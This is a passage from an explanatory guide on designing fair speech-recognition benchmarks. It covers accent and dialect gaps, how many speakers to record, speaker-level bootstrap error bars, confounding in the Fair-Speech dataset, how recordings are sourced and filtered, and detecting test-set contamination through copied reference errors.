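One system, FunASR-Realtime, had the lowest rate on all six. Yue and Wu, the two dialects with the lowest rates, are also the only two for which Tu and colleagues took recordings from existing datasets. Developers may have trained on similar material, which could partly explain the lower rates for these two dialects.

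The Min result measures something different from the others. Because Min is very difficult to write in characters, Tu and colleagues scored the systems against Mandarin translations. A system that wrote down the speaker's exact words would lose points to one that translated them. (The other dialects also lack a fully standard spelling, which can turn a reasonable transcript into an error.)

In *The ML-SUPERB 2.0 Challenge*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2025) tried to cover many more varieties. They assembled ten minutes of test recordings for each of 93 accents and dialects, for a competition at the speech technology conference Interspeech. Teams uploaded their models to a server, which returned only the final scores. The teams did not know which varieties the test contained, so they could not tune their models to it.

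Three teams entered five systems. The lowest character error rate on the accents and dialects was about 38.5%, 30.2 points below the 68.7% of the organisers' strongest self-supervised baseline. But much of this improvement reflects the choice of baseline, since Whisper, which the organisers ran without further training, already had a rate of 44.3%.

Whisper's error rate was 28.0% for varieties of languages in its training data and 59.9% for the rest. The average over all 93 varieties therefore mixes errors on unfamiliar dialects with errors on languages the system was not trained on. Ten minutes per variety can also include only a few speakers. The design is good for comparing systems across a wide range of speech, but weak for judging how well any of them handles a particular dialect.

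### Whether the gaps are closing

In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger systems are steadily closing the gaps between varieties. If they were, a benchmark might soon have less need to measure those gaps. The researchers ran 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings and, in each set, compared a standard variety (American or southern British English) with the accent that had the highest average WER.

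The average gap ranged from 9 points for Irish English to 26 points for Vietnamese-accented English. The gap narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In one of these, it widened again with the four newest systems and was back at its historical average with the last of them.

Progress was also uneven from one system to the next. On one set of simple sentences, Meta's MMS had a WER 65 points higher for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, than the system released before it. Metzger and colleagues suggest that developers rarely notice such setbacks because they seldom test for them. The reports that introduced the 16 systems describe 61 evaluations on English benchmarks, but only 12 used a benchmark designed to include several accents.

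The study provides stronger evidence that large gaps remain than that they have stopped shrinking. With only 16 systems, a modest downward trend would not reach statistical significance. Four of the eight sets come from the same collection, ALLSSTAR, so they are not independent. Choosing the worst of up to 22 accents makes the gap larger than it would be for a typical accent. The systems also come from different organisations with different aims. MMS, for instance, was meant to cover more than 1,000 languages, not to improve on its predecessor in English.

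### Natural speech or the same script

Benchmark builders can let speakers of each variety talk naturally or ask them all to read the same text. Natural speech captures the full disadvantage a group faces, including any that comes from its words and grammar, but topics and situations may differ between groups. A shared script removes those differences and isolates the effect of the voice.

The two designs can support different conclusions. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues found that five commercial systems had an average WER of 35% for Black Americans and 19% for white Americans. Mojarad and Tang report that the gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, so Koenecke and colleagues traced it mainly to how the systems processed sound. Yet in Mojarad and Tang's own study, a grammar feature harmed recognition of an utterance more than a pronunciation feature did. Both results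 can be true, because grammar features are much rarer in most of the places that Johnson and colleagues studied. A shared script would still miss their effect completely, because everyone who reads "she is happy" aloud will say "is".

Reading aloud can also weaken an accent, as Sanabria and colleagues point out, because people tend to read in a more standard way than they talk. Second-language speakers may instead stumble over unfamiliar words when they read. Metzger and colleagues report that some of the latest systems still have gaps of about 10 points on simple scripted sentences and 20 points on unscripted speech.

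EdAcc includes both read speech and conversation. Before each conversation, both speakers read the same short passage, which begins "Please call Stella" and contains many sounds that vary between accents. Researchers can compare the gap in WER between two varieties in reading with the gap in conversation. If the gap is much larger in conversation, pronunciation in careful speech does not fully explain it. The conversations were hard for the systems of the time, with Whisper's WER at 19.7% on EdAcc compared with 2.7% on clean audiobooks.

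The same method works for models that answer speech instead of transcribing it. *VIBE* (2026) measures how such models' responses vary with the speaker's accent. Its main accent test uses recordings of people reading a single paragraph. A second test, with more varied sentences and 24 speakers with other first languages, ranks the models similarly (correlation 0.76). This supports using a shared script to compare models, but not to estimate the exact size of an accent gap in daily use.

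### Synthetic voices

Real speakers reading the same script differ not only in accent but also in things like reading speed and microphone quality. Synthetic voices allow tighter control. In *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) used a Google speech generator to produce 120 texts in ten styles, such as cheerful or whispered, and 24 voices that combined two genders, three age bands and four accents. They then asked two commercial voice models comprehension questions about the texts. The table gives the share of correct answers.

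| Accent of the synthetic voice | OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 | Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live |
|---|---|---|
| General American | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| Indian | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Spanish | 89.6% | 91.2% |
| Mandarin | 88.1% | 89.8% |

Since the words were identical, the differences must come from the sound of the voices, but not necessarily from the accents as real people speak them. One generator made all the voices, and it may produce a Mandarin accent that is exaggerated, too uniform or less clear. Shamsaie and Modarressi acknowledge this and checked their method against real conversations. Across ten open models, the gaps between groups in synthetic speech correlated at 0.86 with those in real speech, which is encouraging but does not rule out faults in particular voices.

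Their quality control may also have made the gaps smaller. They ran the synthetic recordings through a speech recogniser and regenerated any in which it got more than 5% of the words wrong. This removes faulty recordings, but also the hard-to-recognise accented ones that matter most to such a test.

Synthetic voices suit quick, repeatable checks of whether accent alone changes a model's output. They don't include a dialect's words and grammar unless someone writes them into the script, and 24 voices from one generator do not reproduce the variety among thousands of real speakers. To measure how often a system fails people in Glasgow or Noakhali, a builder has to record people there.

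## How many speakers to record and how to balance them

Five hours of speech from two people costs about as much to transcribe as five hours from 100 people, but it is much weaker evidence about a region. Both people may happen to mumble, or to speak as clearly as newsreaders. Recording them for longer would only measure those two voices more exactly.

Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, showed that results from a small number of speakers can be very misleading. They tested one type of system on LibriSpeech's two test sets, which contain thousands of recordings but only 40 and 33 speakers. The table gives men's word error rate (WER) divided by women's, with 95% confidence intervals. An interval that includes 1 is compatible with no difference.

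| Test set | Speakers | Treating recordings as independent | Allowing for differences between speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 40 | 0.86 (0.76 to 0.97) | 0.88 (0.67 to 1.14) |
| Other | 33 | 1.34 (1.23 to 1.46) | 1.28 (0.93 to 1.76) |

Under the first method, the system is significantly worse for women on one set and for men on the other. Under the second, there is no significant difference on either set. A few men or women who were easy or hard to recognise could have produced both results.

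Liu and colleagues also simulated two groups with the same true error rate and 5,000 utterances each. A sound test should report a difference in about 5% of such simulations. When speakers varied widely, a test that ignored this variation reported a difference in 14.9% of simulations with 500 speakers per group and 42.6% with 100, although the amount of speech was the same.

### More people or longer recordings

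A speaker's measured error rate differs from the group's average for two reasons. The person may be easier or harder to recognise than others, and the words they happened to say may be easy or hard. Longer recordings reduce only the second effect. If σ is the spread (standard deviation) between speakers and s is the random error in measuring one speaker, the average over n speakers has a variance of

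(σ² + s²) / n

Suppose a builder can record 200 minutes of speech from a group whose average WER is 15%, with a spread of 15 percentage points between speakers. Suppose also that people say 150 words a minute and that errors occur independently. The random error s in one speaker's WER is then about 0.9 points for a ten-minute recording and 2.9 points for a one-minute recording. Recording 20 people for ten minutes each gives a group average with a standard error (the average's typical distance from the true value) of 3.4 points, while recording 200 people for one minute each reduces it to 1.1 points.

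In practice, errors come in clusters, for example when a speaker keeps repeating an unusual name, which makes s larger. Adding speakers still helps more than lengthening the recordings, unless the recordings are extremely short. Builders still have reason to record each speaker for several minutes, since recruiting costs money and a longer recording covers more topics.

### Averaging within each speaker first

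Dividing all errors by all words can give talkative speakers too much influence. Suppose nine speakers record 1,000 words each, with a WER of 10%, and a tenth records 9,000 words with a WER of 40%. The pooled rate is 25%, although nine of the ten people have a rate of 10%. Herron and colleagues therefore recommend calculating a rate for each speaker first and then averaging over speakers:

Group error rate = (rate of speaker 1 + … + rate of speaker n) / n

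This gives 13% in the example. Herron and colleagues calculate each speaker's rate by averaging the WERs of that speaker's utterances. That makes one error in a two-word command count as much as 15 errors in a 30-word message. Dividing the speaker's total errors by their total words avoids this.

If the target population is hours of speech, the benchmark's builder may want talkative people to count for more. The weights should then reflect how much each person talks in daily life, which may have little to do with how much they recorded.

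### The sample-size formula

Suppose a benchmark compares two groups of n speakers each, and speakers' scores have the same standard deviation σ in both groups. Each group's average score has a variance of σ²/n, so the difference between the averages has a variance of 2σ²/n and a standard error of σ√(2/n).

Two requirements determine n. First, the test should rarely report a gap when none exists. For a 5% risk, counting errors in both directions, the measured gap must exceed zα = 1.96 standard errors. Second, the test should usually find a gap that does exist. The chance of finding it is called power. For 80% power, the true gap δ must lie another zβ = 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, because chance will make some measured gaps smaller than the true one. Together these give

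δ ≥ (zα + zβ) × σ√(2/n)

and solving for n gives

n ≥ 2(zα + zβ)²σ² / δ²

With a spread of 0.15, or 15 percentage points, a gap of 10 points requires 2 × 2.8² × 0.15² / 0.1², or 36 speakers per group after rounding up. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of speakers:

| Spread between speakers | 10-point gap | 5-point gap | 2-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 4 | 16 | 99 |
| 10 points | 16 | 63 | 393 |
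| 15 points | 36 | 142 | 883 |

The smallest numbers are too optimistic because the formula assumes that averages follow a bell curve, which is doubtful for four people, and that the builder already knows the spread.

Herron and colleagues estimated the 15-point spread from the voice commands in Fair-Speech. For a 10-point gap, they use the same formula and get about 35 speakers. They call the test one-sided, meaning it looks for a gap in one direction only, but a one-sided test has a zα of 1.64 and needs only 28 speakers, so their figure fits a two-sided test. A two-sided test is better for most benchmarks because builders seldom know in advance which group will do worse. Herron and colleagues cite some studies in which systems did worse for women and others in which systems did worse for men.

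A pilot with a few dozen speakers gives a better estimate of the spread than a figure from another dataset. The spread also depends on the system, so builders should measure it on several systems and plan for the largest value.

### What the national benchmark can detect

The invented national benchmark has 20 speakers in each of its 52 cells. Turning the formula round gives the smallest gap that the builders have an 80% chance of detecting, again with a spread of 15 points inside each cell:

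| Comparison | Speakers in each group | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|
| Two single cells | 20 | 13.3 points |
| Two regions, conversation only | 60 | 7.7 points |
| Adults in two regions, all styles | 100 | 5.9 points |
| Two whole regions | 260 | 3.7 points |

Twenty speakers per cell are too few to compare cells, unless the gap between them is very large. To detect a 10-point gap between any two cells, the builders would need 36 speakers in each, or 1,872 in all. A 5-point gap would require 7,384 in all. The cells are still useful because they give every region the same mix of styles and ages.

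Children and adults can be compared fairly only on the three styles they share, because children have no broadcast or lecture cells. Comparing all 240 children with all 400 adults would mix the effects of age and style. On the shared styles, there are 240 speakers in each group, and the smallest detectable gap is 3.8 points.

Testing many pairs also produces false alarms. The grid contains 214 pairs of cells that differ only in style, only in age or only in region. If no real differences existed, about 11 of these pairs would still show a significant gap at the 5% level. The builders should therefore choose a few main comparisons in advance and use a stricter threshold when they make several. For example, four regions form six pairs, and dividing the 5% risk equally among them raises the smallest detectable gap between regions from 3.7 to 4.6 points.

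### Error bars from resampled speakers

Once the recordings exist, builders can estimate the uncertainty directly with the bootstrap, a method that creates many artificial test sets from the real one. For speech, it should draw whole speakers:

1. From the 20 speakers in a cell, draw 20 at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some speakers will appear twice or more, and others not at all.
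2. Do the same in every other cell and recalculate the score, keeping all the recordings of each speaker drawn.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and sort the results. The range that remains after cutting off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% is the 95% confidence interval.

*How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* (2026) uses 1,000 draws of whole speakers in this way. Drawing single utterances is simpler but treats 40 utterances from one person as if they came from 40 people. Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, tested the effect in a simulation with 3,000 utterances in blocks of 30, where each block could represent one speaker. When utterances within a block were strongly correlated, only 41.2% of the nominal 95% intervals from drawing single utterances contained the true value. Drawing whole blocks raised this to 95.9%.

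Liu and Peng then compared two real systems on the AMI meetings. The newer system's WER was 1.80 points lower, with a confidence interval of 1.67 to 1.94 points when they resampled utterances and 1.51 to 2.09 when they resampled blocks, each containing one speaker's utterances in one meeting. Even with only 135 blocks, the wider interval is still narrow because both systems transcribed the same people. A speaker who is hard for one system is usually hard for the other, so much of the variation between speakers cancels out. Comparing systems therefore requires far fewer speakers than comparing groups of speakers.

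The block should contain everything that varies together. On a second dataset, Liu and Peng drew whole conversations as blocks, because the people in a conversation share a topic. If the 20 speakers in one of the national benchmark's conversation cells talked to each other in pairs, the cell contains only ten independent conversations, and its error bars should be based on those ten.

For datasets that do not identify their speakers, *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) estimates from the data which utterances belong together and resamples those groups. Publishing an anonymous number for each speaker is much safer than estimating the groups.

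*Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström, 2024) recommends reporting confidence intervals instead of only stating whether a difference is significant. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if no real gap existed, and it depends on both the size of the gap and the amount of data. This is a problem for the leaderboard in *ASR-FAIRBENCH* (Rai, Rahangdale and colleagues, 2025), which multiplies part of a system's fairness score by p/0.05 when a gap is significant. Recording more speakers would usually make p smaller and so lower the score, even if the gap stayed the same.

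Resampling speakers describes the uncertainty about only one trained system, so a researcher testing whether a training method reduces gaps also has to train the system several times. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, trained six versions of one speech model that differed only in the random seed, which sets things like the order of the training data. On Fair-Speech, the WER for Black speakers varied by 4.68 points across the six versions, while the usual interval for a single version was only 1.76 points wide. All six did almost equally well on clean audiobooks, so an ordinary check would have missed this variation. The effect was weaker with more varied training data.

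### Dividing a fixed number of speakers

The national benchmark puts the same number of speakers in every cell. This suits comparisons between groups but is not the most efficient way to estimate a single national error rate.

Suppose a group makes up a share W of the population, its speakers' scores have standard deviation σ, and n of its speakers are in the benchmark. The group contributes W²σ²/n to the variance of the national average, and one more speaker reduces this contribution by about W²σ²/n². If the reduction is larger in one group than in another, moving a speaker to that group improves the estimate. The best division therefore makes the reductions equal, which means that n is proportional to W × σ. This rule, called Neyman allocation, puts more speakers in groups that are large or varied.

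In the following invented example, people aged 18 to 84 make up 75% of the population, children 20% and people aged 85 and over 5%. The spread is 10 points among those aged 18 to 84 and 20 points in the other two groups. The last two columns give the 95% margin of error, in percentage points.

| Division of 300 speakers | 18–84 | Children | 85 and over | National average | Gap between 18–84 and 85 and over |
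|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By population share | 225 | 60 | 15 | ±1.5 | ±10.2 |
| Neyman allocation | 180 | 96 | 24 | ±1.4 | ±8.1 |
| Equal groups | 100 | 100 | 100 | ±1.7 | ±4.4 |

Neyman allocation gives the most precise national average, but its advantage over equal groups is only 0.3 points. Equal groups nearly halve the margin of error for the gap between groups. They are usually the better choice for a benchmark meant to reveal such differences, as long as the builder weights the groups by population share when calculating the national average.

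Neyman allocation also requires knowing the spreads in advance, and they differ between systems, so a division that is ideal for today's systems may not suit later ones. If a builder mainly wants a national average, a reasonable compromise is to give every group enough speakers for the planned comparisons and divide the remaining speakers by Neyman allocation.

### When groups differ in more than one way

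A comparison with enough speakers can still be confounded if the groups also differ in something else that affects recognition. Liu and colleagues simulated this too. Their two groups had the same underlying error rate, but another factor, which could represent background noise, raised the number of errors by about 11% wherever it was present. It affected 90% of the utterances in one group and 10% in the other. A direct comparison showed a significant gap in 83.3% of the simulations. Including the factor in the statistical model reduced this to 5.1%. Recording more people would have made the direct comparison more misleading, because the error bars would have narrowed around a biased estimate.

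Fair-Speech is the best-documented real case. Meta paid 593 people in the United States to record 26,471 commands for a voice assistant. Veliche, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition*, reported these results for Whisper large-v2, among other systems:

| Attribute | Group | Speakers | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Women | 321 | 3.86% |
| | Men | 272 | 7.91% |
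| Age | 18–22 | 84 | 4.46% |
| | 23–30 | 95 | 4.62% |
| | 31–45 | 285 | 7.48% |
| | 46–65 | 129 | 3.65% |
| Ethnicity (two of seven groups) | White | 124 | 3.96% |
| | Black | 180 | 9.52% |
| First language | English | 482 | 6.11% |
| | Other | 111 | 3.78% |

Several of these results are suspicious. Ageing can hardly explain the high rate at 31 to 45, and most studies find non-native speakers harder to recognise, not easier.

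Herron and colleagues reanalysed the dataset with Whisper-medium, a version of wav2vec 2.0 trained on audiobooks, and a multilingual model adapted to English. They removed noisy recordings and extreme speakers, then compared only groups that differed in a single attribute, such as men and women of the same age band, ethnicity, first language and income level.

The apparent disadvantages of men and of people aged 31 to 45 disappeared. Men had much higher error rates than women in some combinations and much lower ones in others. The disadvantage of Black speakers remained in all three systems. It also helps explain the odd result for first language, because Black speakers were the only native English speakers who were clearly harder to recognise than non-native speakers.

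The larger share of Black speakers among the men probably explains only part of the gender gap. Black speakers' WER is 9.5%, compared with about 4% for everyone else. If men produced 70% of Black speakers' utterances and gender itself had no effect, the expected rates would be about 6.5% for men and 4.9% for women, a much smaller gap than the one reported. Even if men produced all of Black speakers' utterances, the men's expected rate would be about 7.6%, slightly below the reported 7.9%. The system may have done especially badly on some Black men, which an average over many combinations can hide.

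Other systems show the same disadvantage for Black speakers. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) found that Black speakers had the highest WER of any ethnic group in all nine models tested. The most accurate model had a WER of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. For Whisper large-v3, the rates were 10.3% and 9.4%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

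The cause of this gap depends partly on how Meta collected the speech. Ginjala and colleagues write that everyone read the same sentences, so differences in vocabulary cannot affect the results. But Veliche and colleagues, who made the dataset, write that participants received broad prompts, such as how they would search for a song, and answered with their own commands. They chose this method because reading aloud sounds less natural. The dataset's page, Meta's *speech fairness dataset*, also calls the commands "unscripted". The groups may therefore have differed in word choice as well as pronunciation, and the WER gap alone does not separate the two effects.

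### Thin cells and missing labels

A benchmark quickly runs out of speakers when it compares people who differ in only one attribute. Fair-Speech has four age bands, two genders, seven ethnic groups and three income levels, and it separates native from non-native speakers. That makes 336 combinations, with fewer than two speakers in each on average. Even dividing speakers by a single attribute can leave too few in a group. *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* has only two speakers aged 45 to 60, and it warns against strong claims about its smaller groups.

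When gender and age seemed to make no difference, Herron and colleagues stopped separating speakers by them, which left more people in each remaining group. This is sensible, but a gap that loses significance when the data are split may still exist, because splitting makes every comparison less precise. A confidence interval from −1 to +1 point nearly rules out an important gap, while one from −10 to +10 points leaves the question open.

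Searching small groups for the best and worst results is even riskier. In Herron and colleagues' reanalysis, the group with the highest WER for Whisper was one combination within the Native Hawaiian category, although Native Hawaiian speakers as a whole did much better than Black speakers. The researchers decided which groups were large enough with the sample-size formula, which requires fewer speakers when the measured gap is large, so a gap that is large by chance can make its own sample look sufficient. Builders should choose the smallest gap they care about before they see any results.

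A benchmark's designers also can't adjust for attributes that nobody recorded, and it's easy to overlook whether a speaker called by phone. Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, cite evidence that telephone compression degrades women's speech more than men's. If the benchmark doesn't record which speakers called by phone, this difference can look like an effect of the voice alone.

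It is unclear whether Fair-Speech includes speaker IDs. Meta's page mentions unique numbers for participants, but Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings of self-supervised speech recognition*, write that the dataset lacks speaker IDs, and *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* says the same. This casts doubt on the averages by speaker in the earlier reanalysis, whose lead author is also Herron. Without IDs, confidence intervals have to treat utterances as independent, which probably makes them too narrow. With about 45 utterances per speaker and a correlation of 0.05 between them, the true intervals would be about 1.8 times as wide. The gap of 5.7 points in the most accurate model is probably too large for this to change the conclusion, but it might change the conclusion for smaller gaps.

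### Whether to remove outlying speakers

Herron and colleagues excluded speakers whose error rate was more than three standard deviations above the mean. Some had an average WER of over 100%, which the researchers attribute to their individual peculiarities. One such speaker can dominate the average of a small group.

However, the rule can remove one speaker with a very high WER but keep two. Suppose 19 of the 20 speakers in a group have a WER of 10% and one has a WER of 100%. The mean is 14.5% and the standard deviation is 20.1 points, so that one speaker is 4.2 standard deviations above the mean. Removing them lowers the group's rate to 10%. If two of the 20 speakers have a WER of 100%, the standard deviation grows to 27.7 points and both are only 2.9 standard deviations above the mean. Both therefore stay, and the group's reported rate is 19%, which is 9 points higher than with one such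 speaker.

A representative benchmark especially needs to include people whom a system fails completely. If such failures are more common in one group, removing those speakers hides part of the gap between groups. Builders should first listen to the recordings and read the transcripts, then correct or delete faulty items, such as silent files or transcripts attached to the wrong recording. They should keep clear recordings of people the system cannot understand in the main score. They can also report the median WER across speakers, which a few extreme speakers barely affect, and the number of speakers with a WER above, say, 50%.

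## Obtaining recordings and keeping them out of training data

Once benchmark builders know how many speakers they need in each group, they can reuse existing corpora, take speech from public video or record new speakers. These sources differ in cost, consent, metadata (information about the speakers) and risk of contamination, where test recordings or transcripts end up in a model's training data.

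| | Existing corpora | Public video | New recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Licences and checking | Screening and transcription | Recruitment, recording and transcription |
| Consent | Limited to what speakers agreed to at the time | A licence from the uploader, seldom from everyone who speaks | Can cover the exact use |
| Metadata | Fixed and often incomplete | Mostly guesswork | Speakers can supply it |
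| Contamination risk | High | Lower for recent videos | Low until publication |

Existing corpora are the cheapest source because they usually come with transcripts. Srivastav and colleagues built the Open ASR Leaderboard from them. But developers may have had years to train on the same recordings. Benchmark builders must also follow the original terms of use. For example, Mozilla Common Voice (2025) released a test set of spontaneous speech under a licence that waives copyright, but users must agree not to reshare the dataset or try to identify the speakers.

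Public video costs nothing to record and includes situations that would be hard to stage. Tu and colleagues used only video with a Creative Commons licence, which lets others reuse it. Such a licence does not show that everyone in a video agreed to be in a benchmark. This is a particular problem with children, since a parent normally has to consent.

New recordings cost the most, but the builders can choose the speakers, ask about their backgrounds and explain how they will use the speech. If a benchmark mixes sources, each group should contain the same mix.

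### Whose speech the filters remove

Builders who use online video have to discard unsuitable material, and each filter affects some speakers more than others. For *GigaSpeechBench*, Tu and colleagues worked in five steps:

1. They searched YouTube for channels that appeared to contain the right language or regional variety.
2. From these channels they chose videos with spontaneous conversation, preferably recent ones.
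3. They removed videos longer than one hour and recordings that were largely unintelligible.
4. An annotation company cut the remaining audio into short segments, transcribed them and marked unusable ones as invalid.
5. The company checked the transcripts, and the researchers removed any remaining faulty segments. They also left segments shorter than half a second out of the scores.

The table lists the speech that these rules are most likely to remove. The right-hand column follows from the rules, but Tu and colleagues did not measure it.

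| Filter | Speech most likely to disappear |
|---|---|
| Creative Commons licence | People who keep YouTube's standard licence |
| Clear signs of the language or variety | People who never mention where they come from |
| Spontaneous speech | Newsreaders and presenters with a script |
| One-hour limit | Long podcasts, livestreams, sermons and public meetings |
| Intelligible audio | People with poor microphones or noisy homes, and groups who talk over each other |
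| Intelligible speech | Young children, people with speech impairments and speakers of strong dialects |
| Mainly the target language | People who constantly switch between languages |
| No personal information | Names, addresses and phone numbers |
| At least half a second | Short answers such as "yes" and "no" |

The one-hour limit is meant to stop a few speakers or sources from dominating the benchmark. But it excludes longer videos entirely, so someone who only publishes three-hour conversations is left out. It also does not limit the number of videos per channel, so ten one-hour videos from a single channel could fill the ten hours for an English accent. Taking at most ten minutes from each speaker would prevent both problems, but builders would first have to work out which segments belong to the same person.

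The intelligibility filters are the hardest to get right. A benchmark needs a reliable reference transcript, so nobody can score a system on speech that no human understands. But intelligibility depends on the listener. An annotator from Edinburgh may reject a Shetland speaker whom a neighbour would understand easily. If annotators reject many such speakers, the benchmark will make systems look better on that dialect than they are. Builders can ask a second listener from the speaker's area to check a segment before discarding it.

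Removing personal information protects people but also removes some of the words that matter most, such as the phone numbers in a voicemail. Benchmark builders can ask new speakers to say invented names and numbers instead.

Tu and colleagues relaxed the language filter once, to add a separate Tagalog set in which speakers switch between Tagalog and English. Benchmark builders could publish how many minutes each of the other filters removed from each group, because a filter that removes 5% of the speech from one region and 40% from another changes the benchmark's regional mix.

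### Choosing clips because recognisers disagree

Bhogale and colleagues combined new recordings with internet video in *Vimarsha*. For the new recordings, they recruited about 5,100 people from 356 districts of India and balanced them by age, gender, occupation, education and region. These recordings total 43.3 hours, or about 30 seconds per person. That is too little speech to judge a model's performance on individual speakers, but the number of speakers makes averages over large groups precise.

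Error rates for individual districts are less reliable, because each district has only about 14 speakers on average. If speakers' error rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the gap between two such districts has a standard error of 5.6 points. Bhogale and colleagues report word error rates (WERs) of 18.2% in Hassan and 23.3% in Chikkaballapur, two districts in southern Karnataka, and chance could easily explain that difference. Chance is less likely to explain the 54.9% in Koppal, further north. However, some districts supplied speakers of more than one language, so a district's rate may also depend on which languages its speakers used.

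The internet part contains 56.1 hours of speech. Bhogale and colleagues started from a list of subjects such as news, education and politics, and used a language model to turn names from related websites into YouTube searches. They cut the videos into clips and kept a clip if either three separately trained recognisers produced very different transcripts or a sound classifier detected difficult conditions, such as noise or laughter. They then sampled these clips evenly across 86 types of sound.

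Disagreement between recognisers is a useful sign of difficulty because measuring it requires no human transcript. If three recognisers give three different versions of a sentence, at least two are wrong. Builders can therefore search thousands of hours of video and pay to transcribe only the clips likely to reveal weaknesses.

The resulting set is much harder than the new recordings. The average WER of the two best systems rose from about 10–15% to 27–34%. Amazon's system went from 12.2% to 36.8%, and GPT-4o Transcribe from 35.8% to 89.0%. The researchers had discarded the clips that were easy by both measures and sampled evenly across sounds, which made rare ones such as yodelling as heavily represented as common ones. The differences therefore show which systems perform badly on difficult audio, but 89% is not an estimate of GPT-4o Transcribe's average error rate on Indian internet video.

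Selecting clips by disagreement also misses some hard ones. If all three recognisers replace an unfamiliar dialect word with the same standard word, they agree and the clip looks easy. This could happen often when the recognisers were trained on similar data.

Builders can find hard clips and still estimate the average if they give every clip a known chance of selection. Suppose a search finds 10,000 clips of equal length. In this invented example, the recognisers disagree on a fifth of them:

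| | Recognisers disagree | Recognisers agree |
|---|---|---|
| Clips found | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| WER of the system under test | 30% | 5% |
| Chance of selection | 1 in 2 | 1 in 20 |
| Clips selected | 1,000 | 400 |
| Clips that each selected clip represents | 2 | 20 |

The system's WER on all 10,000 clips is 10%. Testing only the clips with disagreement would give 30%, and a plain average over the 1,400 selected clips would give 22.9%. To recover the true average, the builders divide each clip's errors and words by its chance of selection. If clip i has eᵢ errors, wᵢ reference words and a selection probability of pᵢ, then

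Average WER = (e₁/p₁ + … + eₙ/pₙ) / (w₁/p₁ + … + wₙ/pₙ)

This gives each clip in the second column ten times the weight of one in the first, and the result is again 10%. With random selection, the estimate will vary somewhat around that value.

Reweighting the published *Vimarsha* clips can't account for clips that had no chance of selection, so the builders would also need to transcribe a small random sample of the clips they rejected. Even then, the average would describe the videos their searches found, not Indian speech in general.

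### How contamination happens

The most direct form of contamination is training on the test recordings and their transcripts. The training data may instead include only the transcripts, if they come from published texts. Developers may also train on very similar recordings, or try many versions of a model and release the one with the best benchmark score. Neither practice is strictly contamination, because no test data enters the training set, but both can improve the score more than they improve accuracy elsewhere.

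Few developers publish their full training data, so outsiders usually have to look for signs in a model's output. Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) at Hume AI, a voice AI company, did this for 11 open models in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*. Hume AI presented the study in August 2026 with Hugging Face, which hosts the Open ASR Leaderboard. The researchers looked for cases where the audio provides no good basis for producing the reference transcript. A model that produces it anyway must be using some other clue.

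### Copying errors in the reference

The first test uses mistakes in the transcripts of VoxPopuli, a set of European Parliament speeches. *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition* (Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird) gives the example of a speaker who clearly says "Thank you, Mr President", but the reference transcript contains only "Mr President". Six of the 11 models also left out "Thank you".

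To find such mistakes, Lebryk and colleagues looked for places where four accurate models all contradicted the reference in the same way. They found 1,113 suspected errors, affecting about 3% of the reference words and 40% of the clips. Of these suspected errors, 93% also appeared in a set of human corrections.

The six models with the lowest WERs on VoxPopuli, 5.4 to 5.8%, reproduced 18 to 30% of the reference errors. The other five had WERs of at least 6.5% and reproduced no more than 10%. The table gives the share that each model reproduced under three conditions. For the middle column, the researchers added eight seconds of unrelated conversation to the end of each clip. The last column uses parliamentary speeches from June 2026, after all the models' training had ended.

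| Model | VoxPopuli | VoxPopuli with added conversation | New parliamentary speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30% | 6% | 12% |
| Canary-Qwen | 23% | 5% | 15% |
| Granite Speech | 21% | 20% | 12% |
| Higgs Audio | 21% | 3% | 17% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 19% | 5% | 19% |
| Parakeet v2 | 18% | 6% | 12% |
| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | 9% | 4% | 9% |
| Moonshine Streaming | 6% | 4% | 10% |
| Voxtral Mini | 4% | 3% | 13% |
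| Kimi-Audio | 3% | 4% | 14% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 2% | 2% | 7% |

Adding conversation left the original speech unchanged, yet five of the six models with low WERs then reproduced only 3 to 6% of the errors. These models could therefore transcribe most of the passages correctly, but did so less often when the whole recording sounded like VoxPopuli. For the same five models, adding a piece of VoxPopuli to synthetic speech in the voices of new parliamentary speakers raised the share of reproduced errors by 4 to 10 points more than adding a piece of ordinary conversation did.

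The new speeches complicate the picture. The six models still reproduced 12 to 19% of the errors there, and the other five reproduced 7 to 14%. None of the models can have trained on these speeches. The parliament's written record often omits opening courtesies, so a model can learn this habit from older speeches and apply it to new ones. For Phi-4, the rate was as high on the new speeches as on VoxPopuli, so this test gives no evidence that its copying is specific to the old recordings. For Cohere Transcribe, the fall from 30% to 12% is much harder to explain by habit alone. (The two sets contain different speeches and errors, so the comparison is approximate.)

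Copying can affect a ranking even though only 3% of the reference words are wrong. Reproducing 30% of these errors lowers a model's WER by about 0.9 points, while reproducing 2% lowers it by less than 0.1. That difference is slightly larger than the 0.7-point gap between the worst of the six leading models and the best of the others.

Lebryk and colleagues also altered the internal activity of some models to suppress the copying. For Cohere, Canary and Parakeet, the share of reproduced errors fell by 82 to 92%. These models became more accurate, with WERs falling by 25 to 40% against corrected references, but their WERs rose against the benchmark's original references.

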